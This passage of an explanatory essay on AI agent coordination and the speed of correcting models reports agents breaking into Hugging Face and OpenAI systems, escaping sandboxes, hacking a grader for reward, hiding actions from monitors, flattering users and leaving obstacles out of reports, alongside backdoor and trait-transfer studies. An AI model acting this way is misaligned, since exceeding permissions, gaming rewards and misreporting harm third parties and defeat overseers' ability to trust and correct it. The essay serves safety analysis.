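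The clearest example of an agent building on another's work involved PHASEONE10841, as it called itself, which had started the main board. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget asked for its notes, and PHASEONE10841 sent a file of its findings and unfinished projects. The new agent read that PHASEONE10841 had already inspected a piece of code, so it decided not to repeat the inspection. It then organised work for hundreds of agents and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

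Ways of communicating spread too. On 9 July one agent created a mailbox, a place where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, did the same, and this time others joined in. When a further mailbox appeared that day, another agent inspected it and about seven minutes later created its own, which eventually collected 124 entries.

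On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, several agents began signing their messages cryptographically. A later group found the board and adopted the practice, though METR did not investigate that period. So a custom could pass to agents that had not helped create it.

METR believes that the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have, even if it had run for a very long time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. This is the closest thing to cumulative culture yet seen among AI agents outside the laboratory. However, METR had no group of solo agents for comparison and found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped. It also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and warns that these readers may have exaggerated how impressive the coordination was.

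The group was much worse at getting rid of a false belief. After reading a paper about the evaluation, the agents concluded that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI's version didn't check this, but hundreds of agents spent days on projects based on this belief. The belief was hard to test because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer.

Some of the shared behaviour may also have come from the weights. OpenAI had erased an earlier board on 6 July, but by 8 July agents in new runs were again leaving each other messages, which they could not have learned to do from the erased board. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they started so quickly.

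### Compared with human culture

| Feature | Among people | Among AI agents so far | Shown for AI agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | Imitation, teaching and writing | Copied files, notes and habits | Yes, in and outside experiments |
| Selection of ideas | People test methods in use and often imitate the successful | Mostly copying what is visible, with some choice by score | In part |
| Accumulation | Knowledge beyond what one person could invent | Revised instructions, inherited programs and joint projects | Suggested, but not reliably better than solo work at equal cost |
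| Duration | Hundreds of thousands of years | Usually days or weeks | No |

AI agents already have some advantages over people in passing on what they learn. They can copy a long file exactly and read it in minutes. They also often understood messages on the July board that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. That similarity could also be a weakness if every reader makes the same mistake as the writer.

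Selection works best when someone supplies a reliable score, as the competitions did for AgentGA. Without one, the agents have to judge ideas themselves, which Byrnes considers essential to progress. The wiki agents followed whatever they came across, and the agents on the July board never discovered that the check they feared did not exist.

A human group can keep an invention for centuries after losing its inventor, but the AI groups kept theirs only as long as the files were left in place and new agents kept reading them. Even without a lasting culture, though, a group can change faster than its correctors can respond. On 11 July, after one agent shared a discovery, the proportion of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent.

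## Correcting models by retraining: from the GPT-4o rollback to the pauses of 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, recognised the mistake and brought back the older version, all within five days. On 11 July 2026 nearly all the agents then using the shared board joined the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice until 19 July. In both cases staff acted within about a day of understanding what was wrong, but they took much longer to reach that understanding in 2026.

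### Five days of flattery

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

In that account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer one, published on 2 May, explains that OpenAI trains its updates by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of scores for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety. This time it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the new score and several other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

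A simplified version of such a mix has two scores:

total = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

Here w is the weight on users' approval. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If w starts at zero and one change to the training adds 0.2 to it, the honest answer still scores higher overall, by 0.76 to 0.58. If three such changes are combined, w is 0.6 and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.68, so every update makes flattery more likely. OpenAI's real changes had also looked beneficial when its staff tested them one at a time.

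OpenAI also tested the combined model, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it, as one would expect if training had taught it to earn a thumbs-up. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the test results looked good, and later called this the wrong decision.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a description of sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them, so that their answers look better without being better. Approval was a poor criterion in the same way as a single hen's egg count. The trial with users could not expose the problem because it relied on much the same criterion.

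The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from complaints and other signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the older version, which took about 24 hours because a hasty switch could have caused new faults. OpenAI took about three days to detect the problem, a few hours to make the first change and another day to replace the model fully.

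This fault was easy to notice, since anyone could see the flattery in their own conversations. It was also easy to reverse, because OpenAI had kept the older weights. In natural selection, there is no saved copy of an earlier population to restore. But restoring the older weights did not fix the training process. OpenAI still had to change its reward scores and add tests for sycophancy, or the next update might have had the same fault.

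### Sixty-eight days before the alert

The attack on Hugging Face had a much longer history. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates when the agents acted and the later dates when people understood what the agents were doing.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note for others during training | Nothing yet |
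| 26 May | One reached the internet without permission | In late May a team saw internet access and use of a message board |
| 26 June | They gained administrator rights over a service for downloading software | No response recorded |
| 4 to 8 July | Their heavy use crashed the service, and they later built a new board on it | Security staff opened an incident and rebuilt the service |
| 11 to 13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July |
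| 19 July | They gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters | An alert went off, and OpenAI began stopping the runs |
| 20 to 21 July | | OpenAI traced the attack to its own models and said so publicly |

Sixty-eight days passed between the first note and the alert, and for about 54 of them somebody at OpenAI knew part of what was happening. But the people in charge of responding to the July outage did not realise that the agents had a message board or how much they were using it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

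Staff fixed the service as they would have after any security fault and did not change the models' weights. OpenAI later concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Even the last step involved some luck. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

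Frequent updates did not help, because training was rewarding the fault. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved and found that attempts to probe the test system and forbidden messages between agents both became more common as the run went on. In one case, an agent tasked with recreating a piece of software broke into the testing system, copied the original and earned a high reward.

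The tasks also encouraged persistence. The hacking evaluation had 898 problems, including 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved problems made up 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task had little reason to stop, so it tried riskier methods. OpenAI is now developing training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking about it or stopping safely.

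OpenAI (2026) says that it deactivated the model that had led the attack, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. It did not try to repair the model. As with GPT-4o, OpenAI withdrew the weights as the quick remedy and left retraining for later models.

OpenAI also thinks it could have caught the agents sooner. It has software that monitors a model's reasoning and alerts staff to misbehaviour, but it was not running this software on the hacking evaluation. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made this estimate in hindsight, when researchers already knew what such an attack looks like.

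Another case took about as long to discover. On 18 June, OpenAI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of it only in August, 44 to 74 days later. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

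### Two pauses and a cancelled release

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI added network controls, monitoring and stricter alignment requirements, then on 28 August restarted the large run it had paused.

About three weeks later, another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company admitting that agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the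 flaws the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October.

OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that an agent could trivially use while hiding from its monitors, which is a narrower claim than saying no route exists. The day before, METR and Redwood had reported several weaknesses found in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

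On 28 September OpenAI said it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model was more persistent in finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The correction lag for the public was zero only because OpenAI's tests caught the fault before release, whereas its tests of GPT-4o had missed that model's fault.

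GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after that announcement. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI held back the earlier version because it was not good enough at staying within its permissions or telling users what it had done. The evidence that the new model is better in these respects is mixed. In its safety summary, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem, headed "Blocker Deception".

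So the delay may have kept a worse model from the public without producing one better aligned than the model already on sale. We would need GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests to tell whether the extra work helped.

### How much models improve during the lag

A repair that takes two months may arrive after newer models have replaced the one it was meant for. If some measure of ability doubles every T days, then over a lag of L days it grows by a factor of

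2^(L/T)

The usual measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR's January 2026 figures gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, were close to four months. The lags in the table are roughly those of the GPT-4o update and the 2026 agent incidents, plus a one-year lag for comparison.

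| Doubling time | 4 days | 60 days | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.03 | 1.6 | 17 |
| 4 months | 1.02 | 1.4 | 8 |
| 196 days | 1.01 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

The choice of doubling time hardly matters for a correction that takes four days, but it changes the result almost fivefold for one that takes a year. The doubling time is also hard to determine. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks, and the best models had reached that limit by the spring. The institute's estimate uses tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, so it does not measure quite the same thing as METR's. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds a steady rise of about 14 points a year since late 2024. That is faster than before,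 but index points cannot be converted into a doubling time.

The formula describes the best models available, not the faulty one: GPT-4o's weights did not improve while OpenAI was deciding what to do. The growth matters because each new model may have the old fault along with more ability, or may need a different repair. With a four-month doubling time, a two-week pause holds back growth of about 8 per cent, and competitors may not pause at all. The benefit of a pause comes mainly from the repairs that staff make during it.

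Task length is also a poor measure of danger. A model can encourage someone's delusions in a chat without carrying out a long task. After the July attack, OpenAI tested how often a model would try to compromise its surroundings during the hacking evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get, even though its weights, and so its underlying ability, were the same.

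The formula can also understate the danger. It gives growth of less than 2 per cent between 8 and 11 July, when the agents went from rebuilding their board to running commands on another company's servers. They combined several flaws, each of which gave them access to the next. A small gain in ability can make a very large difference when one more flaw is enough to break into a system, though at other times even a large gain may make none.

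### When retraining hides a fault

Developers may stop seeing a fault because they have removed it or because it has become harder to see. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that OpenAI also found Astra's reasoning much harder to monitor. The number of flags depends on both:

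flags = faults × share detected

Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitors flagged 80 per cent of the cases, or 80. If they flagged Astra 40 times and were just as good at catching misbehaviour, Astra misbehaved 50 times. If they caught only 40 per cent of its cases, it misbehaved 100 times and had not improved. Detection may not have fallen that far, because monitors can also look at what a model does, which it cannot easily disguise. Researchers can measure the detection rate by planting known faults and counting how many the monitors catch.

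Some experiments support this concern. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it said 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the habit. They also trained models with a similar hidden habit to behave well on prompts that had provoked the bad behaviour. This could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well in more of the tests. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

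Hubinger's team planted the fault, so the experiment shows that training can fail to correct one, but not how often such faults arise on their own. A related problem is that newer models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. In the summary quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that unchanged alignment scores mean developers are losing ground. The scores are certainly weaker evidence than they used to be, but his conclusion goes a little too far, because a model can recognise a test and still behave the same way outside it.

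A test can also miss a fault simply because it is rare. If a fault appears in 1 of 100,000 conversations, a test of 5,000 conversations has about a 5 per cent chance of showing it. If 500 million people each have one conversation in the first week after release, it appears about 5,000 times. Wide use is therefore a very good way to find rare faults, but people are harmed in the process.

### Faults that pass to the next model

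A developer may withdraw a model after its answers have been used to train its successors. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues tested whether a trait could pass between models through unrelated data. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a plain list, then trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60 per cent of its answers, up from 12 per cent before the training.

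Worse traits could pass the same way. When the lists came from a model the researchers had trained to misbehave, the copy picked up some of the misbehaviour, even after they had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. So someone checking the data for harmful content might find nothing to remove.

A network with one weight, w, helps explain this. Suppose w × 1 determines the numbers it generates and w × 3 determines its preference for owls, with w starting at 1. If training on owls raises w to 1.2, the numbers also shift from 1 to 1.2. When a second copy, still at w = 1, learns to match those numbers, its w rises to 1.2 too, and its preference for owls rises from 3 to 3.6. The effect is weaker in real networks because they have so many weights, but training a copy to match a model's outputs still tends to move the copy's weights towards that model's.

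The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting weights, because the second model could then match the numbers through other adjustments. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because developers often build several versions from one base. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If one version in such a series has a fault and writes training data for the next, restoring an earlier version still works, but patching the current one may not. The developer has to know which data the faulty model wrote and how far back the fault goes.

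### Weights and harm that nobody can take back

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone because it controlled the computers the model ran on. A developer that publishes a model's weights can publish better ones later but can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. If 10,000 people have the old weights and 95 per cent of them switch within a month, 500 still have the fault, and nobody can set a date by which it will be gone. Some may keep the old version because they want the behaviour the developer tried to remove.

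Published weights can also help with correction. Hugging Face investigated the break-in using open models it ran itself, as OpenAI acknowledges. Outsiders who have the weights can look for faults that a company has missed. Publishing weights therefore helps everyone find faults sooner, but each user still has to replace their own copy of the model.

Some harm also remains after a perfect correction. Hugging Face could revoke stolen credentials, but GPT-5.6 Sol agents had copied some private evaluation data into a public collection, and anyone who saw it there may have kept it. Restoring the old GPT-4o likewise could not reverse what people had done on the updated model's advice during those five days. Halving the lag before a correction halves the damage when harm builds up steadily, but makes no difference to harm done all at once on the first day, which can only be prevented. Yudkowsky's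 argument that developers get one real try is about the extreme case of this second kind of harm.

### AI that corrects AI

OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. Its monitors can now alert researchers and security staff automatically. For the most serious alerts, the person on call should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown with no person involved. People don't need to know why an agent misbehaved to stop it, so this part of a correction could become as fast as the agents.

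Finding and removing the cause takes longer. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which it set AI systems to work as automated researchers on ten alignment failures. If such systems can devise and test remedies, they could shorten the repair considerably, but they start from a failure that somebody has already recognised. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took 68 days to recognise the failure and then about a day to trace the attack and stop the runs.

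The same kind of AI also speeds up the research that makes models more capable. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece, which makes the figure less certain. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first publicly released model that it had rated "High" for AI self-improvement.

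If AI makes correction and capability research faster by the same factor, k, the growth during a lag does not change:

2^((L/k)/(T/k)) = 2^(L/T)

Developers gain only if correction speeds up more than the growth of ability does. If correction takes 60 days, with 50 for detection and 10 for repair, and ability doubles every 120 days, ability grows by a factor of 1.41 before the correction is complete. If AI makes repair five times as fast but also halves the doubling time to 60 days, the lag falls to 52 days, but the growth factor rises to 2^(52/60), or 1.82. If AI instead cuts detection from 50 days to 5 and leaves repair at 10, with the same 60-day doubling time, the factor is 2^(15/60), or 1.19. In this example, better monitoring limits growth before the correction far more than faster repair does, even though it does nothing to explain the fault.

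Some steps will not speed up much. Managers have to decide whether a warning justifies stopping an expensive run, and in late May 2026 one warning did not reach the right people. Outside reviewers need access and time to verify a company's repairs. Some faults appear only after weeks of customer use, and faster computers do not shorten that time.

Developers also need a corrector they can trust. Christiano's careful breeder had the same difficulty, because a supervisor chosen by mistake could approve others like itself. A monitor built from the same base model as the agents it watches might have inherited the same fault, and might also classify their misbehaviour as normal. Cloud's results suggest using a monitor with different starting weights. That would block the route by which the preference for owls spread, though two models trained on much the same text could still miss the same problems.
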